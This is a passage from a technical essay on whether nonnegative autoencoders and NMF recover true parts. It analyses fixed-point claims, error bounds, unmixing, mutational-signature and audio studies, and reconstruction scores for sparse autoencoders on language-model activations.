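| ReLU, ReLU, spectral normalisation | zero or more | zero or more | 0.0061 | 0.0063 |
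| ReLU, ReLU, spectral normalisation | positive | zero or more | 0.0059 | 0.0059 |
| Tanh, Swish | zero or more | zero or more | 0.0041 | 0.0041 |
| ReLU, sigmoid | zero or more | either sign | 0.0031 | 0.0025 |
| ReLU, sigmoid | either sign | either sign | 0.0042 | 0.0052 |

A network that always returned the average MNIST image would have a loss of about 0.067. A loss of 0.0063 therefore means the network explains about 91% of the variance, and a loss of 0.0031 means it explains about 95%.

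The sigmoid network is the only one with a guaranteed unique fixed point, but its reconstructions are by far the worst. Because its weights and biases are nonnegative, its output pixels can't fall below 0.5, so it can't produce a black background. An output of the same mid-grey in every pixel for every digit would give a loss of about 0.231, so this network barely responds to its input.

Requiring strictly positive weights, which makes the one-ray theorem applicable, quadrupled the loss of the tanh network but made no real difference to the ReLU network. The network with nonnegative weights and free biases had the lowest loss. It beat the unconstrained network in both versions of the paper, though by less in the published one. The unconstrained network could have used the same weights, so its higher loss must be due to training that found a worse solution, not to a lesser ability to reconstruct.

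Free biases also remove weak scalability, so the one-ray result no longer holds. In the leaky bars example, we can keep the encoder, with its 2% leak, make the decoder's patterns ten times stronger, and give each output pixel a bias of $-5$ and a sigmoid. This network exactly reproduces an image of roughly $(0.991,\,0.991,\,0.009,\,0.009)$ and the same image upside down. Every pixel still influences every other, but the two images aren't on the same ray. The negative bias and the sigmoid push each bar towards fully on or fully off, which cancels the effect of the leak.

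### How many fixed points were there really?

Piotrowski and colleagues looked for fixed points by applying the trained networks repeatedly from different starting images. On MNIST, the results resembled a noisy average of the digit classes, not any single digit. They repeated the experiment with networks trained only on images of zeros. The unconstrained network must have a fixed point in both cases because its outputs lie between 0 and 1, but repeated passes found one only when it was trained on all of MNIST. Without monotonicity, repeated passes need not converge.

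They report several fixed points for the normalised ReLU network with nonnegative weights, and say that these probably form an interval. This conflicts with the spectral radius they give for the network. On nonnegative images the network computes $Wx+b$, where $W$ is the product of its weight matrices and $b$ is the combined effect of the biases, so a fixed point solves $(I-W)x=b$. This equation has exactly one solution if the spectral radius of $W$ is below 1.

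The paper's text gives a radius of 0.93 for MNIST, but its table gives an average of 0.988 over ten runs, with a standard error of 0.0004. Those runs varied too little for 0.93 to be typical of them. The earlier version has a similar mismatch (0.93 in the text and 0.98 in the table), so the text probably kept a figure from some other run. Either value allows only one fixed point.

Slow convergence could explain the extra images. At a radius of 0.988, the slowest-fading difference from the fixed point shrinks by 1.2% per pass, so it takes about 57 passes to halve and about 380 to fall to 1% of its starting size. If the iterations stopped early, different starting images would have led to different final images.

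The tanh networks can't have a segment of fixed points either, although Piotrowski and colleagues suspected that they did. Doubling a positive input to tanh less than doubles the output, so the uniqueness proof rules out two different fixed points with the same set of nonzero pixels. For example, the single-pixel network $T(x)=\tanh(2x)$ has only two nonnegative fixed points, 0 and about 0.96. A tanh network can therefore reproduce several images exactly if they differ in which pixels are nonzero, but it can't reproduce the same part exactly at two different strengths.

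### Does a spectral radius near 1 help?

An autoencoder's output is the result of the first of the repeated passes, so its reconstruction error is the distance that pass moves the input. Piotrowski and colleagues reason that a network that converges slowly to its fixed points should move the input only a short distance on the first pass, and thus reconstruct it well. For scalable networks of the kind described above, the radius is a lower bound on a factor that governs the speed of convergence, and a factor near 1 means slow convergence. They therefore recommend a radius close to 1, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a small reconstruction error.

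One experiment tested this idea by rescaling the first layer of the trained ReLU network with positive weights to give radii from 0.92 to 1.2. The loss was lowest near 1. But the network had been trained at a radius of 0.987, and rescaling the layer mainly dims or brightens all its outputs. The experiment therefore shows that changing the brightness of a trained network's output increases the loss, which would be true of almost any good autoencoder.

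The radius also appears to matter little in the other results. The tanh network has a radius of 0 and a loss of 0.0063, about the same as the normalised ReLU network's 0.0061. Before normalisation, the ReLU network had a radius of 1.01, which is just as close to 1, and Piotrowski and colleagues describe its loss as high. A network that replaces every pixel with the average of the whole image has a radius of exactly 1 and removes all contrast in one pass.

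How well a ReLU network reconstructs its inputs depends on how many directions it preserves, and the radius describes only one of them. With the leak, the two-bar network multiplies overall brightness by 1 and the contrast between the bars by 0.96, so it preserves both fairly well. The averaging network also multiplies brightness by 1, but it multiplies contrast by 0. In their discussion of future work, Piotrowski and colleagues similarly expect good reconstruction if the inputs lie close to the span of the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are near 1. That seems a better target than the radius, but they did not test it.

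### Where one fixed point is an advantage

Most of the follow-up work concerns deep equilibrium models. For each input $x$, such a model solves an equation $z=g_x(z)$ and outputs the solution $z$, a fixed point of $g_x$, instead of applying a fixed sequence of layers. A unique fixed point makes the output well defined, and different inputs can still produce different outputs because each has its own equation. *Positive Concave Deep Equilibrium Models* (Gabor, Piotrowski and Cavalcante, 2024) uses the theory of scalable maps to build a model with exactly one solution per input and a guarantee that repeatedly applying $g_x$ converges to it at a geometric rate.

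Later proofs of uniqueness rely less on monotonicity. They measure the distance between two strictly positive vectors by their largest ratio in either direction:

$$d(x,y)=\max_i\,\lvert\ln x_i-\ln y_i\rvert.$$

Monotonic, weakly scalable maps never increase this distance, and a map that shrinks it by a fixed factor has exactly one positive fixed point. *Subhomogeneous Deep Equilibrium Models* (2024) proves uniqueness for maps whose output grows more slowly than a fixed power $\mu<1$ of the input's scale. *Global stability of Michaelis-Menten networks* (2026) uses the same distance for networks based on a saturating law from enzyme chemistry. Its proof treats activating and inhibiting links the same way and doesn't assume monotonicity. A network therefore doesn't have to be purely additive to have a single fixed point. These results don't show whether such networks learn parts.

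### Is "sufficiently well" good enough?

Piotrowski and colleagues conclude that a well-trained nonnegative autoencoder can process its inputs "sufficiently well" for some applications, and that many applications don't need perfect reconstruction. In the earlier version of the paper, they went further and called perfection "neither desirable nor achievable".

Exact reconstruction is achievable in principle, since the leak-free bars reproduce every sum of their parts. The claim that it is unachievable is more reasonable for digits, which are not exact sums of 200 patterns. Exact reconstruction also isn't a sensible goal in itself, since a dictionary can achieve it and still be unreadable, as the eigenfaces showed.

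Piotrowski and colleagues' case for approximate reconstruction is weaker. It rests on test losses from MNIST and earlier work, and on an analogy with the brain, which they describe as processing sensory information adequately rather than perfectly. But whether a reconstruction is adequate depends on its use, and the MNIST experiments test only reconstruction, not other tasks such as recognising the digit. The theory also doesn't establish how many images the autoencoder returns nearly unchanged. They tried to bound the error near a fixed point using the norms of the weights, but the norm of the product was about 95 for the tanh network, too large for a useful bound. They leave the question to future research.

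The paper also doesn't examine the hidden units. It includes pictures of fixed points but not of the dictionaries, and it doesn't measure how sparse the codes are or compare them with known parts. The losses show that these networks can redraw a digit fairly accurately from 200 nonnegative numbers, but it would take a separate test to show whether those numbers correctly describe the digit's strokes.

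## If the reconstruction is inexact, are the parts still right?

The two-bar network with the 2% leak reconstructed the image $(3,3,1,1)$ with a residual of length 0.08. Its code was $(2.96,\,1.04)$ instead of $(3,1)$, so the errors in the image and the code were both small. With other dictionaries, the code can be badly wrong even when the residual is equally small.

### When the dictionary is known

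Let the columns of $D$ be the patterns of the dictionary, and suppose that two codes $h$ and $h'$ both rebuild an image $x$ to within $e$:

$$\lVert x-Dh\rVert\le e,\qquad \lVert x-Dh'\rVert\le e.$$

By the triangle inequality, the two reconstructions are at most $2e$ apart, so $\lVert D(h-h')\rVert\le 2e$. The smallest singular value of $D$, written $\sigma$, is the smallest factor by which $D$ can change the length of a vector, so $\lVert D(h-h')\rVert\ge\sigma\lVert h-h'\rVert$. Together these give

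$$\lVert h-h'\rVert\le\frac{2e}{\sigma}.$$

If one of the two codes is the true one and rebuilds the image exactly, the same argument gives $e/\sigma$.

The bars $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ have $\sigma=\sqrt2$, so with $e=0.08$, any two acceptable codes differ by at most 0.11. The leaky network's code was 0.057 from the true one, which equals $e/\sigma$.

The two-pixel patterns $(1,1)$ and $(1,0.9)$ are nearly the same. Their smallest singular value is about 0.051, and the bound rises to 3.1. Nonnegative codes can be this far apart. The image $(3.055,\,2.942)$ is within 0.08 of the reconstructions from both $(3,0)$ and $(0.85,\,2.26)$. The second part is absent from one code and the stronger of the two parts in the other, and we can't tell from the reconstructions which code is right.

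### More patterns than pixels

The bound is useless when the dictionary has more patterns than the input has dimensions. Some combination of patterns then adds up to zero, so $\sigma$ (taken over all the patterns) is zero, and codes can differ even if the reconstruction is perfect.

A square of four pixels, for instance, has six possible two-pixel strokes: two vertical, two horizontal and two diagonal. A uniform square, $(1,1,1,1)$, can be written as the sum of the two vertical strokes, the two horizontal strokes or the two diagonal strokes. All three codes are nonnegative and reconstruct the square exactly.

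Sparsity can restore the bound. If each code has at most $s$ active units, $h-h'$ involves at most $2s$ patterns, so $\sigma$ can be the smallest singular value of any group of $2s$ patterns. For the six strokes with one active unit, that value is 1, so two acceptable codes differ by at most $2e$, or 0.16 in the example. With two active units the bound fails again, because the uniform square has three different codes that each use two units.

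For larger dictionaries we can estimate $\sigma$ from how similar the patterns are. Let every pattern have length 1 and let no two have a cosine similarity above $c$ in absolute value. For any difference $v$ with at most $2s$ nonzero entries,

$$\lVert Dv\rVert^2\ \ge\ \bigl(1-(2s-1)\,c\bigr)\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

With $c=0.01$ and 32 active units, $\sigma$ is at least 0.61 and the codes differ by at most $3.3e$. With $c=0.1$, the guarantee holds only up to five active units. Codes with six may still be right, because the estimate assumes the worst possible arrangement of patterns. But it also assumes that the true code is as sparse as the one the network found, which is usually unknown.

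If the dictionary is nonnegative too, there is some protection that doesn't depend on sparsity. The earlier rule that no unit can add more to a pixel than the pixel's own brightness still holds if we allow an extra $e$, because the error at a single pixel can't exceed the length of the residual. For every pixel $i$ in the pattern of unit $j$,

$$h_j\le\frac{x_i+e}{d_{ij}},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the weight of pattern $j$ at pixel $i$. If the top-right pixel is blank and $e=0.08$, each of the three strokes that cross it has an activation of at most 0.08. The other three strokes are linearly independent, so one blank pixel settles most of the ambiguity.

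This limits invented parts only where the image is dark, and it rules out nothing on the uniform square. It also sets no lower limit on any activation, so it can't prevent a part from going missing.

### A missing part can cost one per cent

The image $(10,10,1,1)$ is ten times the top bar plus one times the bottom bar. A network that uses only the top bar misses the bottom bar completely and returns $(10,10,0,0)$. This reconstruction still captures 200 of the image's squared norm of 202, or 99%.

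The residual has length $\sqrt2$, so the bound allows the code to be off by 1, and $(10,0)$ differs from $(10,1)$ by exactly 1. That error is small compared with the whole code but as large as the entire second part. Squaring makes the imbalance worse, since a part a tenth as strong as another contributes only a hundredth as much to the squared norm. In general, leaving out part $j$ creates a residual of length at most $h_j\lVert d_j\rVert$, so a part can disappear if that product is below the accepted error.

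A strong part can also go unnoticed if it is rare. Suppose the top bar appears at strength 10 in half of all images, and the bottom bar appears at the same strength in 1% of them, independently. A dictionary with only the top bar explains 96% of the variance. Its error is large on images that contain the bottom bar, but these are too rare to raise the average error much.

Conversely, the code can be right even when the reconstruction is poor. If noise changes $(3,3,1,1)$ to $(4,2,2,0)$, the best-fitting code is still exactly $(3,1)$, because within each bar the noise brightens one pixel as much as it darkens the other. Yet the reconstruction captures only 83% of the squared norm, far less than the 99% above. A least-squares code changes only in response to the part of the noise that combinations of the patterns can reproduce. If the noise is independent and equally strong at $m$ pixels and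 the dictionary has $k$ independent patterns, that part is on average $k/m$ of the squared noise. So a high error matters less when there are few patterns and many pixels, provided that the residual is noise.

### When the patterns have to be learned too

An autoencoder or NMF has to find the dictionary from the same imperfect data, so the patterns themselves may be wrong. For NMF, Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues (2008), in *Theorems on Positive Data*, proved that small enough noise does limited harm. Let $WH$ be a factorisation that would be unique without noise. Then for any accuracy $\epsilon>0$ there is a noise level $\delta>0$ such that, whenever the noise matrix has norm below $\delta$ and the noisy data are nonnegative, the best-fitting factors $W'$ and $H'$ satisfy

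$$\min_{P,\,S}\Bigl(\lVert W-W'SP\rVert+\lVert H-(SP)^{-1}H'\rVert\Bigr)<\epsilon.$$

Here $P$ reorders the patterns and $S$ rescales them. The theorem covers the patterns and their amounts together but gives no formula for $\delta$, so nobody can use it to check whether the noise in a particular dataset is small enough. It also applies to the best possible fit, which an NMF algorithm may not find.

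Laurberg and colleagues used the theorem to show that parts can be determined approximately without exact zeros. In one example, they took factors with a unique factorisation and added a constant to every entry. This removed all the zeros, and the factorisation was no longer unique. With a constant of 0.05 or less, the alternative dictionaries stayed close to the original. With 0.15, they could be very different from it. So if parts are only nearly absent from some images, the collection may still determine those parts approximately.

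#### If every part appears alone

Explicit numbers are available for separable data, in which each part appears on its own in at least one input. *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Vavasis, 2012) analyses a simple method for finding those inputs. The method picks the longest input vector, subtracts from every input its component along that vector, and repeats until it has picked $k$ vectors. This works because, after suitable scaling, every input is a weighted sum of parts with nonnegative weights that add up to at most 1, and such a sum is never longer than the longest part in it. For example, an equal mixture of the two bars is $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$, which has length 1, while each bar has length 1.41.

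Suppose noise moves each data vector by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $K$ be the length of the longest pattern and $\sigma$ again the smallest singular value of the dictionary. The method then finds every pattern to within

$$\varepsilon\Bigl(1+80\,\frac{K^2}{\sigma^2}\Bigr),\qquad\text{provided that}\qquad \varepsilon<\frac{\sigma\,\min\bigl\{\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt{k-1}},\,\tfrac14\bigr\}}{1+80\,K^2/\sigma^2}.$$

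For the two bars, the bracket is 81 and the method tolerates noise of up to 0.0044, about 0.3% of the length of a bar. Even for these ideal parts, a residual of 0.08 is far outside the guarantee. For the patterns $(1,1)$ and $(1,0.9)$, the tolerated noise is about $2\times10^{-7}$. These are worst-case figures, and the method may do much better on ordinary noise, but the guarantee weakens quickly as parts become more alike.

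The method also needs linearly independent patterns, so it could find at most four of the six strokes. Gillis and Vavasis compare it with a slower linear-programming method by Arora and co-workers that doesn't have this restriction. The amount of noise the slower method can handle depends on $\alpha$, the smallest distance from any pattern to the nearest mixture of the others. (Each pattern's entries must sum to 1, and distances are sums of absolute differences.) If the noise $\varepsilon$ is at most a constant times $\alpha^2$, the error in the patterns is at most a constant times $\varepsilon/\alpha$. For the six strokes, $\alpha$ is 1, which is large given a maximum of 2.

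If each stroke appears alone in at least one image, the data determine all six strokes, even with a little noise. But the uniform square still has three equally good codes, so even a method guaranteed to find the right dictionary could report the wrong parts for a given image.

#### If the parts only appear in mixtures

Minimum-volume NMF handles some data in which no part appears alone. It looks for dictionaries that rebuild every input to within $\varepsilon$, with codes that each sum to 1, and chooses the one that fits most tightly around the data, meaning its patterns enclose the least volume, measured by $\det(D^{\top}D)$. The dictionary may have negative entries, so despite its name the method is usually a kind of semi-NMF.

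Until recently the guarantees for this method assumed no noise. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* extends them. The codes must spread out widely enough that

$$\Bigl\{z\ge0:\ \sum_j z_j\ge p\,\lVert z\rVert\Bigr\}\subseteq\{Hy:\ y\ge0\}$$

for some $p$ between 1 and $\sqrt{k-1}$. At $p=1$ every part appears alone. As $p$ approaches $\sqrt{k-1}$, the requirement weakens towards the sufficiently scattered condition, which is enough for uniqueness without noise. With $q=\sqrt{k-p^2}$ and more than two linearly independent patterns, the tolerated noise is

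$$\varepsilon\le C\,\bigl(\min\{q,\sqrt2\}-1\bigr)^2\;\frac{\sigma}{k^{9/2}}\;\frac{q^2}{p^2},$$

where $C$ is a constant that the paper doesn't specify. Within that range, the error in the patterns grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so cutting the noise to a hundredth reduces the guaranteed error only to a tenth.

The dependence on $k$ is severe. If $p^2=k/2$, so that the last factor is 1, going from 10 patterns to 100 reduces the tolerated noise more than 30,000-fold relative to $\sigma$. When the parts nearly appear alone, with $p-1$ at most a small multiple of $1/k$, a second theorem improves on this. The tolerated noise is then proportional to $\sigma/k^{3/2}$, and the error bound is proportional to

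$$\frac{k^{3/2}}{\sigma}\,\varepsilon+k\,(p-1).$$

At the other extreme, as $p$ approaches $\sqrt{k-1}$, $q$ approaches 1 and the tolerated noise falls to zero. No single noise level is safe for all data that meet the plain sufficiently scattered condition, because however small the noise, the method finds a dictionary far from the true one on some such dataset. This is compatible with Laurberg and colleagues' theorem, since their safe level $\delta$ depends on the dataset and can be arbitrarily close to zero.

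Allowing too large an error can also merge parts. With the two bars and a tolerance of 1, a dictionary that contains only the grey pattern $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ rebuilds every mixture within the tolerance. This dictionary has zero volume, so the method would select it over the bars.

Errors in the patterns cause errors in the amounts. If the patterns are off by at most $\eta$, each code is off by at most $(\eta+2\varepsilon)/\sigma$. When $\eta=0$, this reduces to $2\varepsilon/\sigma$, the bound for a known dictionary.

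### Materials in an image

Researchers can test this directly when they know the true parts. Hyperspectral unmixing is a popular case. The task is to recover the spectrum of each material in a scene (the parts) and how much of each material each point contains (the code).

Palsson, Sigurdsson and colleagues tested an autoencoder on several common scenes with established reference answers in *Hyperspectral Unmixing Using a Neural Network Autoencoder* (2018). It compared favourably with other methods and was robust to noise, especially when trained to minimise the angle between input and reconstruction. A deeper encoder didn't necessarily help.

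The angle does not depend on overall brightness. For the image $(10,10,1,1)$, the reconstruction $(5,5,0.5,0.5)$ has an angle of zero, although it misses a quarter of the squared norm. The reconstruction without the bottom bar, $(10,10,0,0)$, misses only 1% of the squared norm but is at an angle of 5.7 degrees. The first reconstruction is therefore better by angle, despite its much larger squared error. That ranking is the better one here for someone who wants to know which materials are present and in what proportions, but the angle would be the wrong measure for someone who needs absolute amounts.

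A single successful run is weak evidence for these networks. *Stable training of autoencoders for hyperspectral unmixing* (Książek, 2021) reports that the results depend heavily on the starting weights, and that some starts lead to degenerate or poor solutions. This makes published methods hard to compare reliably. Pálsson, Sveinsson and Úlfarsson (2022) released the code for every method they implemented in *Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing using Autoencoders*, a critical comparison of such networks, so others can at least repeat the runs.

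The reference answers for outdoor scenes also need some scrutiny, because nobody mixed those materials in known amounts. For *A Critical Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Unmixing for Intimate Mixtures*, Koirala, Das and colleagues prepared 325 uniform mixtures of five clay powders in a laboratory. They knew the recipes, so an error in the estimated amounts is unambiguous. Powders are also a hard test for additive models, because light can bounce between grains of different materials before it reaches the camera, so the spectrum isn't a simple sum.

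### Mutations in tumours

Cancer researchers have compared the two kinds of error in more detail. Each process that damages DNA, such as exposure to ultraviolet light or tobacco smoke, tends to cause a characteristic mixture of mutation types, called a mutational signature. Researchers count the mutations of each type in many tumours and factorise the counts. The dictionary contains the signatures, and the code gives the number of mutations each process caused in each patient.

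Egendal and colleagues chose the signatures themselves in the simulation mentioned earlier, where their autoencoder's error was only about 5% higher than NMF's:

$$s_1=\tfrac16(2,2,1,1,0,0),\qquad s_2=\tfrac13(0,0,0,1,1,1).$$

The simulation included 30 patients, each with about 200 mutations from two processes, and added random counting noise. The expected numbers from the first and second process were 180 and 20 in ten patients, 100 and 100 in another ten, and 20 and 180 in the last ten.

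The small difference in error doesn't reveal a problem with the parts. But the autoencoder is equivalent to convex NMF, so each of its patterns has to be a mixture of patients, and every patient gets at least 10% of their mutations from each process. Apart from noise, the purest patterns it can learn are therefore $0.9s_1+0.1s_2$ and $0.1s_1+0.9s_2$. These have a cosine similarity of over 0.99 to the true signatures and can rebuild the noise-free data exactly. But with this dictionary, a patient with 180 mutations from the first process and 20 from the second has the code $(200,0)$, which leaves out the second process entirely.

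Unrestricted NMF could use the true signatures as its dictionary, but because no patient has only one signature, any dictionary between the mixed patterns and the true signatures fits equally well. The factorisation is therefore not identifiable, even without noise.

The real data came from 1,547 ovary, prostate and uterus tumours. Egendal and colleagues split the patients with each cancer type into training and test sets 30 times. For both methods, they kept the signatures fixed and used nonnegative least squares to find the amount of each signature in the test patients. They then grouped the signatures from the 30 runs and matched the typical ones to COSMIC, the leading library of known signatures. The table gives the average cosine similarity of the matches and the autoencoder's error as a multiple of NMF's.

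| Tumours | Signatures | Error ratio, training | Error ratio, test | Match to COSMIC, NMF | Match to COSMIC, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovary | 4 | 2.17 | 1.63 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Prostate | 5 | 2.24 | 1.23 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Uterus | 8 | 2.61 | 2.45 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

(For NMF on ovary tumours, the paper gives an average of 0.80, but the four similarities it lists average 0.86.)

More than doubling the training error lowered the similarity by only 0.03 to 0.07. The autoencoder's signatures were also about as consistent across splits as NMF's, with average similarities of 0.85 to 0.91 for the autoencoder and 0.86 to 0.94 for NMF. Taken at face value, this suggests that a much less exact reconstruction can still produce nearly the same parts.

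However, the simulation shows that cosine similarity can be high even when the match is imperfect, and the averages hide some real disagreements. The two methods matched the same COSMIC signatures in 14 of 17 cases. In one exception, NMF matched an ovary signature to SBS3, which is associated with faulty DNA repair, with a similarity of 0.95, while the autoencoder's counterpart matched SBS40a at 0.80. Someone using the codes to look for patients with faulty DNA repair would have found SBS3 in the NMF dictionary but not in the autoencoder's.

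COSMIC is also an imperfect reference for these tumours. Most of its signatures came from NMF-based methods, which probably favours NMF, as Egendal and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, previous research had found only nine of NMF's 17 matches, and eight of the autoencoder's, in the same type of cancer. Nobody knows how many mutations each process caused in a real patient, so the study can't measure the error in the estimated amounts, which the simulation suggests would be the inaccurate part.

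### Notes in piano recordings

Audio researchers apply the same methods to spectrograms, where the parts are the spectra of notes and the code records when each note sounds. Özer, Hansen and colleagues compared NMF with nonnegative autoencoders on eight piano recordings in *Investigating Nonnegative Autoencoders for Efficient Audio Decomposition*. The best autoencoder's reconstruction error was 3% to 9% higher than NMF's, and its parts and code were close to NMF's. The same network trained with plain gradient descent had an error 1.2 to 3.2 times NMF's, and its parts differed most from NMF's.

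In this case, the parts looked less accurate when reconstruction error was higher. But Özer and colleagues compared the parts with NMF's output, not with recordings of single notes, so NMF's own mistakes don't count as errors. They also used the musical score to decide in advance which frequencies each pattern could contain and when each note could be active. So the pattern for B4 can't become a blend of B4 and another note's frequencies, however badly the network fits. This is a sensible way to keep parts interpretable, but it requires knowing the parts beforehand.

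### Noise or missing structure?

A good code should leave noise out. For the noisy image $(4,2,2,0)$, a dictionary of four single pixels reconstructs the image perfectly, but its code copies the noise. The two bars leave a large residual but recover the correct strengths. The aim is therefore a residual that contains nothing that belongs in the code, rather than the smallest possible residual.

Laurberg and colleagues compared the two kinds of residual in an experiment with pictures of a man, a dog and the sun. The data were all the possible combinations, which determine the three pictures uniquely. They added random noise to every pixel in one copy of the data, and darkened only the pixels where the man and the dog overlap in another. The darkening imitates a photograph, in which one object hides another instead of adding to its brightness. They ran NMF from 100 starting points for each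 noise level and kept the best fit.

When both kinds of error were small, they did similar damage. As the random noise grew, the factors gradually became less accurate, and the patterns remained noisy versions of the man, the dog and the sun. With the darkened overlap, the error in the factors jumped once the norm of the disturbance exceeded 2.5. The patterns were then the man without the overlap, the dog without the overlap, and the overlap itself. The overlap was not one of the original parts, and the paper's list of patterns no longer includes the sun.

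Laurberg and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of directions in which the data are disturbed. Random noise points in a different direction in each image, so no single pattern can account for much of it. The overlap looks the same every time, so one extra pattern can remove the whole error. Whether the residual repeats across inputs is therefore more informative than its size.

Sound has a similar problem. Two tones of the same frequency can reinforce or cancel each other, depending on their timing, so the amplitude of their mixture in a spectrogram isn't always the sum of their separate amplitudes. A nonnegative model may learn a spurious part to make up the difference.

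Sometimes adding the missing structure to the model is enough. Laurberg and Hansen (2007), in *On affine non-negative matrix factorization*, added a constant offset shared by all inputs and reported that this made the parts and their amounts more accurate. Such an offset would be a natural place for the torso of Donoho and Stodden's stick figure, which otherwise left faint copies of itself in the limbs.

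Another common check is to add patterns until the error on new data stops falling. Adding a missing part should reduce that error, but fitting noise won't, because noise doesn't repeat. Egendal and colleagues chose the number of signatures this way, stopping when one more signature no longer changed the test error significantly. For uterus tumours, the procedure gave four signatures for the autoencoder, six for convex NMF with its usual updates, and 11 for NMF. They used a weighted average of eight for both methods. By this test, NMF's residual still contained structure at eight signatures, while the autoencoder's contained nothing more that it could use after four. So what counts as noise depends partly on the method, even for the same tumours.

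The check also can't show what the structure is. The overlap between the man and the dog would recur in new pictures, so a pattern for that overlap would lower the test error, just as a real part would.

Outliers also cause problems, particularly for methods that look for inputs containing a single part. A damaged image can easily be the longest data vector, and Gillis and Vavasis's method would then select it as a pattern. To filter out outliers, they extract one extra pattern for each possible outlier, compute the codes, and keep the patterns with the largest total activation across all inputs. Outliers have less total activation because, unlike real parts, they don't help to rebuild other inputs. A real part that occurs in only one input would look the same as an outlier, so the procedure would discard it too.

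## What do reconstruction scores say about nonnegative codes of large models?

Nobody knows the true parts of a language model's activations, so researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder's output against the right answer, the way they can check results on prepared mixtures of clay. Instead, they rely largely on scores that measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. These scores can be very high even when the code misses much of what the activations contain.

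### From a token to a code

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates at every layer. The autoencoder computes a nonnegative code from the list after a given layer. In Gemma 2 2B the list has 2,304 numbers, and Korznikov and colleagues used autoencoders with 73,728 hidden units for this model, of which 80 to 320 were active on an average token. To read the code, a researcher looks up the labels of the active units. Another language model usually writes each label from passages that strongly activate the unit.

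Because the dictionary is signed, the argument about ink applies only in part. Suppose the activation is $(2,0)$ and the dictionary contains $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$. The code $(1,1)$ rebuilds the activation exactly:

$$1\,(1,3)+1\,(1,-3)=(2,0).$$

Each unit adds something large to an entry that is zero in the activation, and the other unit removes it.

Variance explained measures how close the reconstruction is to the activation. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when it receives the reconstruction instead. The loss here is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, define the score as

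$$\text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}}-L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the whole activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an autoencoder that always returns zeros scores 0%.

This score is rightly unaffected by errors that make no difference to the model, but it can make a mediocre reconstruction look good because the comparison is with deleting the entire activation, which usually ruins the predictions. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) inserted a reconstruction at layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, and the loss rose from 5.29 to 6.21 bits per token. Guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a loss of 16.97 bits. If replacing the activation with zeros reduced the model to such guessing, the loss recovered would be 92%, even though the model's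 top choice for the next token stayed the same in only 67% of cases.

### When the true features are known

Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic activations that fit the usual assumptions behind sparse autoencoders. Each one is a vector of 100 numbers,

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{3200}b_i\,c_i\,f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is a random direction of length 1, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is a positive strength. On average, 20 of the 3,200 features are present. The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 units and a target of 20 active ones. The strengths are never negative, so a nonnegative code is the right kind of code for these data.

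In one setting, where every feature was equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. These were BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, JumpReLU, and Matryoshka, which arranges its units in a hierarchy. BatchTopK had a pattern with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only three of the 3,200 features. Ordinary TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active units for every input leaves training less room to find another way to rebuild the data.

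A well-chosen code could explain most of the variance even with a dictionary that has nothing to do with the true features. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 to it. Subtracting its contribution removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. If 20 steps in a row each removed 12% of what was left, less than 10% would remain. A score of 67% is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder found the true features.

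The other setting is closer to real text, where some features are far more common than others. The most common features appeared in about one input in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only the 7–9% mentioned earlier. Nearly all of that 7–9% were among the most common features.

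This result is less surprising given the feature frequencies, which imply that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. The remaining 57% therefore contribute less than 2% of the variance together, so an autoencoder can leave them out with little effect on its reconstruction score, like the rare bar in the earlier example.

The synthetic features appear independently of one another, unlike real ones, and Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations to make recovery harder. TopK also achieved its near-perfect result with the right number of units and the right average number of active units, and nobody knows either number for a language model.

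### Random patterns on real activations

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues ask how well an autoencoder scores when part of it cannot learn. They trained three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting patterns, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random starting weights, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder can change its patterns, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

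They compared these versions with fully trained autoencoders on four tests. In the labelling test, GPT-4o-mini described a unit from up to 15 passages that activate it, then used the description to predict which of 100 other passages would also activate it. The probing test checks whether a single unit can identify a property such as sentiment or language. Guessing scores 0.5 on both of these tests. The editing test checks whether one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, can be changed without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B. A dash means the paper's text gives no figure.

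| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Labelling (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | about 30% of units above 0.7 |
| Probing (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

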